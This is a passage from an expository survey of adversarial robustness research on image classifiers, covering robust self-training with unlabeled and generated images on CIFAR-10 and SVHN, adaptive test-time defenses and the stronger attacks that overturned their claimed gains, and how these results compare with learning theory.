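In 2019, several research groups tested whether unlabeled photographs make neural networks more robust. Most of these tests used two public collections of small images. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and deer. SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers. It has about 73,000 main training images and 531,000 extra ones that are easier to classify. The attacker can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is about 3 percent of the brightness range.

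Computing the exact robust error of a large network is infeasible, so researchers run an attack on the test images and count how many the network still classifies correctly. The resulting accuracy is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy on those images, because a better attack may succeed where the first one failed. Stronger attacks later lowered many of the figures from 2019.

### The procedure and its loss

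Robust self-training, as Carmon and colleagues define it, has three steps:

1. Train a network on the labeled images in the standard way, without an attacker.
2. Give each unlabeled image x̃ the label ỹ that this network predicts.
3. Train a new network to minimize ΣL(x, y) + w · ΣL(x̃, ỹ), where the first sum runs over the labeled images, the second runs over the pseudo-labeled ones, and w is a weight.

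The robust loss is

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x) + β · max KL(p(· | x), p(· | z)),

where the maximum is over all z in U(x). Here p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for input x. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the network predicts the same probabilities at x and z and grows as they move apart.

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 at x and 0.6 at the most damaging z, so its prediction is correct at both points. The standard loss is 0.11 and, with β = 6 as in these experiments, the stability term is 1.36, which is nearly all of the total loss.

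This loss comes from TRADES, a supervised method that Hongyang Zhang and others published in 2019. TRADES is also the main baseline below. A wrong pseudo-label affects only the first term of the loss.

The algorithm searches for the most damaging z by taking ten small steps that increase the divergence, while keeping every pixel within the allowed range. This search may miss the true maximum. On CIFAR-10, half of every training batch is labeled images, so the 50,000 labeled images together have as much weight as the 500,000 pseudo-labeled ones.

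Another version of robust self-training replaces the search for attacks with random noise. At test time, it classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. A theorem gives a distance within which no attack can change that answer, so researchers can report a certified accuracy that holds against every attack of a given size.

### Fixed pseudo-labels or smoothness alone

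Uesato and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method, which they call unsupervised adversarial training. They compared two ways of using an unlabeled image x. In the fixed-target variant, a first network assigns a pseudo-label ŷ, and the final network minimizes −log p(ŷ | z) at the most damaging perturbed version z of x. The smoothness variant uses no pseudo-labels and minimizes the divergence between the network's own predictions at x and z. Each training step treats the prediction at x as fixed and adjusts the network to bring the prediction at z closer to it.

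The smoothness variant relies on the labeled images for accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with 4,000 labeled and 32,000 unlabeled images, it raised robust accuracy by 12.9 percentage points over methods that use only the labeled images. The fixed-target variant did considerably better, and combining the two gave the largest gain, 21.7 points. On SVHN, the smoothness and fixed-target variants performed about equally well.

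Carmon and colleagues also found that fixed pseudo-labels work better on CIFAR-10 than the predictions of the network being trained. They suggest this is because the first network only has to classify unperturbed images and gets 96 percent of them right. A network in robust training never becomes that accurate, so its predictions are poorer targets.

### Adding half a million photographs

The largest experiments of 2019 took their unlabeled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures that includes CIFAR-10 as a hand-labeled subset. Most of these pictures don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class, so Carmon and colleagues trained a network to recognize the ten classes and an eleventh class for everything else. After removing near-copies of the test images, for each of the ten classes they kept the 50,000 pictures with the highest scores.

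The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. All the methods also use the 50,000 labeled images.

| Method | Added images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust pre-training | ImageNet, with labels | 87.1% | 57.4% |
| Smoothness on unlabeled images | 500,000 unlabeled | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 unlabeled | 89.7% | 62.5% |
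| Standard self-training | 500,000 unlabeled | 96.4% | 0% |

Robust self-training beat the previous best result by 5.1 points and TRADES by 7.1. Training the final network on the same images without adversarial perturbations gave no robustness.

The extra images help partly by preventing overfitting. When Carmon and colleagues trained their network robustly on the 50,000 labeled images alone, its robust accuracy on test images rose at first and then fell. Stopping training at the best point gave a robust accuracy of 54.1 percent. They also tried two schemes for making the training images more varied by altering them, for example by blanking out patches, but the better scheme reached only 51.2 percent.

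The certified version's accuracy against all changes of up to 2/255 per pixel also rose, from 58.6 to 63.8 percent, and its accuracy without an attack rose from 77.9 to 80.7 percent. These changes are much smaller than those in the table, but later attacks can't overturn the certified result, because the certificate covers all changes of up to that size, apart from a small statistical error rate.

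### How much the missing labels cost

On SVHN, the extra images have true labels, so Carmon and colleagues could train with and without those labels. Against changes of up to 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3 percent with the main training set alone, 86.0 percent with the extra images as unlabeled data, and 86.4 percent with the extra images and their labels. Adding the images without labels therefore gave about 96 percent of the gain from adding them with labels.

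However, the first network had learned from 73,000 labels and mislabeled only 1.6 percent of the extra images. The experiment compared true labels with pseudo-labels that were almost all correct, so a small difference was to be expected.

Uesato and colleagues made the test harder by starting with far fewer labels. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 0.01 on SVHN.

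| Data | Labeled images only | With unlabeled images | With true labels for all images | Share of the gain without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labeled and 32,000 unlabeled | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labeled and 60,000 unlabeled | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. The paper claims a share of over 95 percent of the gain, and in one place gives 97.6 and 97.9 percent. Those two figures appear to be ratios of final accuracies, such as 54.1 to 55.5, rather than gains, though the corrected shares are still high.

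Carmon and colleagues varied the number of labels in their large experiment, replacing the removed labels with pseudo-labels. With 8,000 labels, robust self-training matched the robust accuracy of supervised training on all 50,000 labels, and with 2,000 it came within 2 points.

Both experiments needed more labels than these counts include. Carmon and colleagues acknowledge that the network that selected the 500,000 web pictures was trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, but they argue that a slightly worse selection would change little. Uesato and colleagues set aside 10,000 training images for validation, and measuring accuracy on those images requires their labels.

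Najafi and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues also removed labels from standard datasets and found that the unlabeled images helped. Zhai and colleagues added the test images, without their labels, to the training set. Neither group used new images from outside CIFAR-10 or exceeded the best robust accuracy of the time.

### Training on wrong pseudo-labels

To find out how accurate pseudo-labels have to be, Uesato and colleagues split 40,000 CIFAR-10 images into two halves. They trained labeling networks on 500 to 20,000 images from the first half, and the networks' error rates fell from 48 to 7 percent as the number of images grew. They then used these networks to label 16,000 images from the second half and kept the true labels for the other 4,000.

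Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7 to 23 percent. With 48 percent wrong, it was still 6.3 points higher than the best result without unlabeled images. When the researchers replaced true labels with random wrong ones, robust accuracy stayed nearly level with up to 20 percent of labels wrong and fell by less than 10 points with 50 percent wrong.

Standard training was much more sensitive to errors in the first network's pseudo-labels, losing about 0.8 points of standard accuracy for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to the split between accuracy and stability. Robust training on a mislabeled image still teaches the network to give the same answer for nearby images, even if that answer is wrong.

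### Irrelevant images and diminishing returns

Unlabeled images from the web are less useful than unlabeled images from the dataset itself. When Uesato and colleagues repeated the test with 4,000 labels but drew the 32,000 unlabeled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, robust accuracy fell from 54.1 percent to 48.6 percent. This was still 16.2 points higher than TRADES achieved with the 4,000 labels alone.

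Carmon and colleagues tested how much relevance matters by replacing part of their 500,000 selected pictures with random ones from the same collection. Robust accuracy still improved noticeably when half of the pictures were from the selected set, and the gain was close to full at 80 percent. With random pictures alone, adversarial training gained almost nothing. The version with random noise was more sensitive to irrelevant pictures, and when at most 20 percent were relevant, it did worse than without added pictures. The selected set also contained mistakes, especially among pictures labeled as frogs and deer, and the researchers estimate that 90 to 95 percent of the set was relevant.

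Adding more images helped, but with diminishing returns. In the same study, 100,000 added images gave about half the improvement of 500,000. With 40,000, the network did worse than the baseline, probably because the training settings were better suited to larger numbers of images, so these results are only a rough guide to the trend.

In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, using too many web images hurt performance. The networks in the table all have the same depth and were also trained on the labeled CIFAR-10 images.

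| Added pictures | Accuracy without attack | Under a 20-step attack | Under the MultiTargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |

They attribute the drop at 500,000 to irrelevant pictures. They selected pictures using search keywords and the confidence of an ordinary ten-class network, which had no class for pictures outside those ten. The lack of such a class may explain why their results dropped at 500,000 pictures while Carmon and colleagues used that many successfully, although the two groups also trained their networks differently.

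### The results under stronger attacks

The table above also shows how much a gain can depend on the attack. With 200,000 added pictures, the advantage over TRADES is 5.1 points under the 20-step attack but only 0.8 points under MultiTargeted, a stronger attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. Uesato and colleagues reached 56.3 percent under MultiTargeted, 3.7 points better than TRADES, with a network of 106 layers instead of 34. But they didn't train a network of that depth without the added pictures, so the improvement could come from the data, the deeper network, or both. They tested the few-label networks only under the 20-step attack, so the 21.7-point gain might also be smaller under a stronger one.

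The usual test since 2020 has been AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some using the network's parameters and others using only its outputs. AutoAttack lowered almost all earlier estimates of robustness in a large study, according to the paper introducing *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust networks.

The 2019 recipe of robust self-training held up fairly well under AutoAttack. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* that training with the 500,000 web images gives 58.6 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 62.5 percent under the older attack. Without the added images, accuracy drops from 55.4 to 49.2 percent, so the advantage of adding them grows from 7.1 to 9.4 points. The 49.2 percent baseline may be too low, since TRADES kept 52.6 percent under MultiTargeted. Against that figure,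 the advantage would be about 6 points, though the two attacks differ.

On SVHN, Ghosh and colleagues find that the extra images raise accuracy by 10.4 points under the older attack but only 7.0 points under AutoAttack, from 68.3 to 75.3 percent.

### Recovering lost standard accuracy

Robust training usually makes a network less accurate on unperturbed images. The figures from Carmon and colleagues show how much of this lost accuracy unlabeled images recover. The losses in the last column are calculated from the two accuracies, both measured on unperturbed images.

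| Training data | Standard training | Robust training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 84.9% | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10 and 500,000 unlabeled pictures | 96.4% | 89.7% | 6.7 |
| SVHN, main training set | 96.6% | 94.7% | 1.9 |
| SVHN and 531,000 unlabeled images | 97.1% | 97.1% | 0 |
| SVHN and the same images with labels | 98.2% | 97.5% | 0.7 |

On CIFAR-10, adding unlabeled images recovers about 40 percent of the accuracy lost to robust training. On SVHN, it recovers all of the lost accuracy, but the attack is half as large and the loss was small to begin with. When the extra SVHN images have their true labels, standard training improves more than robust training, and a small gap in accuracy reappears.

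Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, who had constructed the staircase example in which robust training harms standard accuracy, studied linear regression without noise in the outputs in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). The best predictor in this setting is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Robust training on a small sample can still increase the standard error, but they prove that robust self-training improves robustness without increasing the standard error.

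Experiments on CIFAR-10 partly agree with the theorem. Robust self-training improved both standard and robust accuracy over ordinary robust training, for rotated images as well as for small pixel changes. But the theorem compares the method with standard training, which was still several points more accurate on unperturbed images. Either the network differs from the theorem's linear model in an important way, or 500,000 unlabeled images that imperfectly match CIFAR-10 are too few.

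### From collected to generated images

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the collection in 2020 because it contained offensive pictures and derogatory labels. Some researchers, including Ghosh and colleagues, still use the 500,000 pictures selected from it in 2019, but most work aimed at the highest robust accuracy now uses artificial images.

These images come from diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a realistic picture remains. Sven Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used a diffusion model that produces pictures without labels, so a separate classifier had to supply pseudo-labels, as in robust self-training. According to Ghosh and colleagues, this work used 100 million generated images and reached about 65 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Better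 Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer model that generates a picture for a requested class. That class serves as the label, so no separate classifier is needed.

The theorems assume that unlabeled data are new independent draws from the true distribution, which generated images are not. A diffusion model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images gets all its information about that distribution from those images and the assumptions built into its design. If it generates images by class, it has also learned from the labels. An older version of the RobustBench table, copied in *Initial Query*, a prompt on Nicholas Carlini's website, likewise marks networks trained with 50 million synthetic images as using no extra data.

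In the experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, one million generated CIFAR-10 images gave 58.4 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as the 58.6 percent from 500,000 collected pictures with the same type of network. Nearly all of the 2019 gain in robust accuracy was therefore possible without new photographs. A fair test of what unlabeled photographs add should compare them with a baseline that also uses generated images.

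The collected pictures also gave higher standard accuracy, 89.7 percent compared with 85.7 percent for the generated ones, and training with them reached its best point in half as many passes. Later results show that more and better generated images can overcome the disadvantage in standard accuracy. The table lists robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The rows also differ greatly in network and amount of computation, so the images alone do not explain the differences in accuracy.

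| Added images | Source of the result | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ghosh and colleagues | 49.2% |
| 500,000 collected | Ghosh and colleagues | 58.6% |
| 1 million generated | Ghosh and colleagues | 58.4% |
| 100 million generated | Gowal and colleagues | About 65% |
| 50 million from a better generator | Wang and colleagues | 70.7% |

Since then, published results have reached about 75 percent. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) obtained about 74 percent by choosing the network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images to make the best use of computation. It projects that results will level off near 90 percent. In a small test, people did no better than that on the attacked images, because some no longer looked like their original class.

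In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 74.97 percent and a standard accuracy of 95.76 percent in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They measured the robust accuracy themselves and describe it as 3.9 points above the top of the RobustBench ranking, but the entry they compare it with has 71.07 percent. Their result is about one point above that of Bartoldson and colleagues.

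Wu and colleagues replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. Transformers tend to overfit small datasets, so they benefit especially from generated images. A smaller transformer reached 71.3 percent with one fifth of the training passes, so a large part of the final result came from a larger network and longer training.

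The same study varied the mixture of real and generated images. Under a 40-step attack, a transformer trained only on the real CIFAR-10 images reached 56.9 percent robust accuracy, and one trained only on generated images reached 73.6 percent. The best mixture, with 90 percent generated images, reached 73.8 percent. Once 50 million generated images were available, adding the original photographs and their human labels to the final training stage hardly improved robust accuracy, though the photographs had already been used to train the generator.

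### Choosing fewer images

Training on so many images takes a lot of computation, and researchers have recently studied whether a small subset would be enough. Ghosh and colleagues look for images near the boundary between classes. They pass each unlabeled image through the network that assigns the pseudo-labels and take the output of the second-to-last layer, a list of numbers that describes the image. They then cluster these lists and favor images that are almost equally far from the two nearest cluster centers. Using only these images leads to overfitting, so they also include images farther from the boundary. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the best mixture had 40 percent of its images near the boundary.

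With 100,000 of the 500,000 collected images, this selection gives 57.8 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 54.2 percent for a random choice of the same size and 58.6 percent for all 500,000. On SVHN, a tenth of the extra images gives 75.2 percent accuracy, practically the same as the full set.

Ghosh and colleagues report that training on CIFAR-10 takes about 15 hours with the selected pictures and 28.5 hours with all of them. Training on the selected pictures is faster because it stops earlier, which is also possible with the full set. When they stopped the full run after the same number of training steps, it reached 57.6 percent with the better of two learning schedules. For collected pictures, then, selection reduces the number of images in the final training stage but gives almost no advantage at equal training time. It also requires collecting all the pictures first.

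The case for selection is stronger with generated images. Training on 200,000 of a million generated images, chosen in this way, gives 57.2 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, while training on the full million for the same number of steps gives 55.9 percent. Ghosh and colleagues also adjusted a diffusion model to produce images near the boundary directly. Generating 200,000 images and training on them took 15.7 hours and gave 57.4 percent, compared with 61 hours and 58.4 percent for generating a million and training until the best result.

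They also tried the method on chest X-rays, where labels require medical tests. They had 852 labeled images, half of them from patients with COVID-19, and used a separate collection of 5,910 X-rays as unlabeled data. Robust accuracy was 53 percent with a random tenth of the unlabeled training images, 56 percent with a selected tenth and 58 percent with all of them. Guessing would give about 50 percent. The labeled test set has only about 170 images, so the 3-point difference between random and selected images corresponds to about five X-rays, too few to tell whether the selection helped.

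## Attacks on defenses that adapt to the test inputs

Unlike the networks in the previous section, which stay fixed after training, some defenses adapt to the test inputs by adjusting the network or cleaning up the images before classifying them. These defenses are the practical counterparts of transductive learning, though many handle one image at a time instead of a batch. Their inventors often reported large gains in robust accuracy, but most of those gains disappeared once researchers designed attacks that account for the adaptation.

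### Tuning the network before it answers

Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) (Wu et al., 2020) adapts the network to each test image. It keeps a labeled set of images for adversarial training. When a test image arrives, RMC finds the closest images in this set, trains the network briefly on them, and then labels the test image. It starts from this updated network when the next test image arrives.

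Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) proposed Dent in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*. Dent changes the network at test time, without labels, to lower the entropy of its predictions, making them more confident. With two classes, for example, a prediction of 90 and 10 percent has lower entropy than one of 60 and 40 percent. Dent adjusts only a small part of the network, mainly the parameters that scale and shift values between layers. It can also blur the input by an adjustable amount. The network returns to its original state after each batch.

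Wang and colleagues argue that adapting to the test inputs lets the defender move last. An attacker improves a perturbation step by step, using the network's gradients, which show how small changes to the image affect the output. If the network changes after every step, the attacker's gradients are always out of date.

The network that Carmon and colleagues trained with 500,000 unlabeled images had 59.5 percent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Dent raised this to 74.7 percent, and a version of Dent that adapts separately to each image reached 82.3 percent. Ten update steps take about 26 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction. The 74.7 percent result used 30 steps, which at the same rate would take about 75 times as much as an ordinary prediction.

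### Letting the attacker simulate the update

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) retested both defenses in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*. Their attacker knows the defense and can run it. Roughly, in each round the attacker perturbs the test images, simulates the network that the defense would produce from them, and looks for perturbations that fool this network and those from earlier rounds. Perturbations that fool many possible networks will probably also fool the defender's final network.

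The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, again for changes of up to 8/255. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any attack they tried.

| Defense | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC on an ordinary network | 0% | 94.2% | 8.0% |
| RMC on an adversarially trained network | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| Dent on the network of Carmon and colleagues | 57.3% | 80.1% | 58.4% |
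| Domain-adversarial training | 0% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial retraining for each batch | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

RMC made the adversarially trained network less robust than it was without the defense. The drop was larger on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where robustness fell from 87.7 to 58.8 percent. This is plausibly because RMC uses the perturbed image to choose the training images for its update, so the attacker can influence the update as well as the input.

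The earlier figures for RMC already suggested a problem with the evaluation. On an ordinary network, RMC's accuracy was 93.1 percent without an attack and 97.6 percent under one of the older attacks. True robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy without an attack, so the older attack was helping the defense.

Dent's gain of 22.8 points under AutoAttack shrank to 1.1. Across seven adversarially trained networks, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4. Differences this small are hard to interpret, since the test used only 1,000 images and the attacks on Dent may be weaker than AutoAttack is on a fixed network. Wang and colleagues had themselves tested Dent on attacks prepared against the fixed network, and found that it still helped. Chen and colleagues used a similar method but sought images that the fixed network misclassifies with high confidence. Dent works by making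 the network more confident, which does little to correct answers that are already confidently wrong.

### Who commits first

A defender who updates the network after seeing the test inputs has an advantage only if the attacker can't predict the update. If the update is deterministic and the attacker knows the training data, the original network and the algorithm, the attacker can compute the network that any batch would produce and search for a batch that fools the network it produces. This search is harder than attacking a fixed network because every change to the batch also changes the network, but such a batch may exist even if it is hard to find.

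Simulating the defense doesn't help an attacker in the transductive theorem of Montasser and colleagues, because the guarantee covers every classifier that passes the learner's checks. RMC and Dent have no such guarantee, so they rely on the attacker failing to find a batch of inputs that defeats them.

The defender can also keep its random choices secret. Chen and colleagues tested a simple defense that adversarially trains a new network from scratch after each test batch arrives. The defender makes the random choices used in training, such as the initial parameters, after the attacker has committed to the batch. The attacker can therefore train similar networks but can't reproduce the defender's. In the experiment, the attacker trained ten such networks and looked for perturbations that fooled them together. These perturbations transferred only partly to the defender's network, which kept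 54.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.3 percent for a fixed network that the attacker could inspect. On MNIST, the accuracies were 94.3 and 86.6 percent, respectively.

This is the clearest improvement among the defenses that Chen and colleagues tested, but the test inputs may not have contributed to it. A network trained once and kept secret would presumably do equally well against an attacker who gets only one attempt. Retraining for every batch matters if the attacker can submit many batches and learn from the answers, but it also repeats the most computationally demanding step.

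Chen and colleagues normally assume that test inputs arrive in a fixed order. They report that an attacker who can instead collect many inputs and choose which ones go into each batch defeats Dent completely.

### Nine defenses re-tested

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined nine other defenses in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Most alter the image and leave the network unchanged. The attacker knows the defense and all its parameters, but not the outcome of any random choices. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255 (2/255 in the second row). It also gives the time per prediction relative to the same network without the defense.

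| What the defense does at test time | Claimed | Re-tested | Network without it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a stable differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects values inside the network | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0% | 59× |
| Shifts the image to raise the loss for all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Shifts the image to raise the network's confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
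| Shifts the image until altered copies get similar predictions | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 518× |
| Corrects the image in one step, using a second network | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Shifts the image until a detector finds no attack | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores structure that altered copies of an image share | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% | 176× |

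The claim in the second row is the result Croce and colleagues got when they reproduced the original test. The inventors had reported 50 percent.

Four of the nine defenses weakened a network that was already robust. Four others raised robust accuracy from zero or near zero, but never above 34 percent. Adversarial training achieves much higher robust accuracy without extra computation at test time. For example, the network of Carmon and colleagues had 59.2 percent in the same study.

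The defense that raises the network's confidence can appear to improve robustness without doing so. It shifts each image so that the network becomes more certain of its original prediction. Apart from rare numerical errors, this can't change the predicted label, so it can't correct a mistake. But it makes the confidence scores nearly flat, which removes information that many attacks need. When Croce and colleagues switched to an attack that uses only predicted labels, the network had 66.6 percent accuracy both with and without the defense. Perturbations prepared on the network without the defense lowered both figures to 63.7 percent.

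Some claims were inflated because AutoAttack, the testing software, by default returns the original image if the attack fails or if the attacked network already misclassifies the image. Several researchers had run AutoAttack on the fixed network and then tested their own defenses on the images it returned. When the fixed network is fairly robust, most of those images are unperturbed. For the defense in the first row, this procedure gave an accuracy of 60.9 percent, while an attack that kept its most damaging perturbation for every image gave 52.2 percent.

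Defenses that need more computation are also harder to test. To attack the generative model in the last row, Croce and colleagues took ten steps per image and averaged over 200 random runs at each step. Those 2,000 runs per image take roughly as long as 350,000 ordinary predictions. A tester with less computing time might have stopped earlier and reported a higher accuracy.

The detector-based method did help on another dataset, SVHN, where it raised robust accuracy from 10.5 to 29.1 percent for changes of up to 12/255. But the original network was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training reaches more than 40 percent.

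### Adding the option to reject

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) combined retraining with abstention in *Two Heads are Better than One*. Their method, TLDR, first trains a network adversarially on both the training images and the perturbed test images, as Montasser and colleagues had suggested. It then abstains on any test image for which a small further change would alter the prediction. Abstaining counts as an error only if the image is unperturbed.

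They also designed an attack for this setting. It simulates the retraining, as Chen and colleagues' attack does, and searches for images that the network will misclassify without rejecting them. If the network is likely to reject or misclassify the original image, the attacker leaves it unchanged. TLDR reached 73.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and 97.2 percent on MNIST under this attack.

The table breaks down the method's CIFAR-10 results by component. Accuracy here means the share of images on which the defense makes no error, and rejecting a perturbed image does not count as an error.

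| Defense | Accuracy under attack | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed adversarially trained network | 44.8% | None |
| Retraining, without using the test images | 51.6% | None |
| Retraining on the test images too | 51.6% | None |
| Retraining with rejection, without using the test images | 72.5% | 17.9% |
| Retraining on the test images, with rejection (TLDR) | 73.9% | 20.8% |

Almost none of the improvement in these experiments comes from information in the test inputs. Rejection adds more than 20 points of accuracy, compared with at most 1.4 from training on the test images. On MNIST, training on the test images lowered accuracy from 97.5 to 96.7 percent with rejection and from 93.5 to 90.0 percent without it.

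Palumbo and colleagues compare their 73.9 percent with 66.6 percent for the best fixed network at the time, but that network had to label every image. If nearly all the images TLDR rejected were perturbed, it gave the correct label to only about 53 percent, roughly as many as retraining without rejection, so the option to reject mostly turned wrong answers into abstentions.

It is less clear how much rejection helps a fixed network, because the paper reports 63.4 percent accuracy for such a network in one comparison and 45.8 percent in another that appears to use the same kind of attack.

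TLDR is based on a theorem for attacks of size r. If the learner finds a suitable classifier, the theorem gives an error bound of the same order as the bound for the 2021 transductive rule. It only requires that some classifier be perfectly robust to attacks of size 2r/3, while the older rule requires one for size 2r. But the learner doesn't know the original inputs, so it has to find a classifier that is stable within r of every perturbed test input, and such a classifier may not exist. In the earlier example, where the training inputs are at 0 and 3 and the attacker moves test inputs to 1 and 2, every threshold that fits the training data fails this requirement, so the theorem gives no guarantee even though the threshold at 1.5 is perfectly robust.

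Abstention also did badly when researchers applied it to neural networks instead of simple classes. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Rejectron on photographs of traffic signs. It rejected images from one standard attack but accepted images that another attack had changed almost imperceptibly, and the network misclassified them. It also rejected harmless images that were slightly brighter than usual. Palumbo and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10 under an attack designed for it. Its accuracy was 14.5 percent at the best setting, at which it rejected nothing.

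### How much an attack can prove

As with fixed networks, an attack sets only an upper limit on a defense's robust accuracy. A stronger attack can lower that limit sharply, as it did for domain-adversarial training, which trains a network to produce similar features for training and test images. Chen and colleagues measured 5.5 percent robust accuracy with an attack on all the simulated networks together. Three weaker attacks made the defense look robust, with accuracies of 66.6 percent under AutoAttack, 60.5 percent under a standard gradient attack, and 54.0 percent under an attack on only the latest simulated network.

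A better attack could also lower the 54.1 percent for retraining and the 73.9 percent for TLDR, and the transductive theorems don't cover either defense. TLDR uses an attack to search for violations of the stability checks, and this search can miss them.

Some newer defenses are designed to be easier to test. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) runs each image through the network twice. The first run predicts a class, and the second switches off neurons that matter little for that class. Gradients can pass through both runs, so an attacker can target the whole defense. But if the first prediction is wrong, the second run keeps the neurons for the wrong class and doesn't help.

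### When computing after the attack provably helps

Despite these failures, adaptation can help in principle. Gluch and colleagues proved in 2026 that a defender who computes after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any defender who publishes a fixed model. In one version of the result, a defender who trains on about K examples and draws about √K more after the attack arrives withstands attackers who have up to about K examples. Any fixed model trained on about K examples fails against some attacker with only about √K examples (about 1,000 when K is 1,000,000), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

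The advantage depends on work that the defender can't do in advance and publish. If the whole answering procedure were small enough to include in the published model, the two kinds of defense would be equally strong. Dent and most of the nine re-tested defenses are published procedures of this kind, which an attacker can run or approximate.

The theorem covers only specially constructed tasks in which an input can have many valid answers, and it relies on several cryptographic assumptions. It therefore doesn't show that any adaptive defense for image classification works. Gluch and colleagues see practical evidence for the same effect in experiments where language models became more robust when they used more computation after receiving a request.

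## Where the theorems and the trained networks agree and differ

Robust self-training has held up better under strong attacks than most defenses that adapt to test inputs, so its results are reliable enough to compare with theory. The closest theorem is the guarantee for GRASS, which, like robust self-training, has two stages.

### The two procedures step by step

| Step | GRASS | Robust self-training on CIFAR-10 |
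|---|---|---|
| First classifier | Learns partial classifiers from the labeled examples | Trains a standard network on 50,000 labeled images |
| Pseudo-labels | For new draws from the data distribution | For 500,000 selected web pictures |
| Second stage | A robust learner with near-optimal error, on the pseudo-labeled inputs only | Approximate robust training on the labeled and pseudo-labeled images |
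| Output | A vote | One network |

In its first stage, GRASS counts a classifier as wrong wherever its prediction changes within a perturbation set, which reduces the number of labels from the order of VC to the order of VC_U. Robust self-training ignores the attacker at this stage, so it resembles the simpler version of GRASS that Attias and colleagues mention, which learns the original class by ordinary methods. Since the 2026 bagging results, that version no longer saves labels in the worst case, so the experiments leave out the only step that still guarantees GRASS an advantage.

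In theory, reaching a given standard accuracy takes fewer labels if a perfectly robust classifier exists. But on CIFAR-10, robust training lowers standard accuracy. The first network of Carmon and colleagues, trained without it, mislabels 4.0 percent of unperturbed test images, while a network trained robustly with TRADES mislabels 15.1 percent. A practical reason not to train the first network robustly is that its pseudo-labels would probably be much worse.

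GRASS assumes that the unlabeled inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. The few-label experiments of Uesato and colleagues meet this assumption because they hide labels within the standard training sets. Even those images required human work, since the people who labeled CIFAR-10 also rejected line drawings and pictures with several objects. The 500,000 web pictures do not meet the assumption. They are the ones that a network trained on the CIFAR-10 labels classified most confidently, so pictures near the boundaries between classes are probably too rare. The extra SVHN images also differ from the test images. The first network mislabels 3.4 percent of the test images but only 1.6 percent of the extra ones.

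No one knows whether any network is perfectly robust on CIFAR-10 images. Uesato and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network with nearly 100 percent robust accuracy on its training images and 46 percent on test images. Networks can therefore fit 50,000 images robustly, but this doesn't show that any network has zero robust error on the whole distribution. The best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 75 percent, so the agnostic guarantee of 3η + ε is safer to apply.

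The second stage of GRASS needs a learner whose robust error is close to the lowest in the class, and the proofs build such learners from exact RERM. Carmon and colleagues instead search for attacks in ten steps. To limit computation, they also stopped training after 39,000 updates, or about 100 passes over the labeled images but only ten over the web images. They expected longer training to help, though not dramatically.

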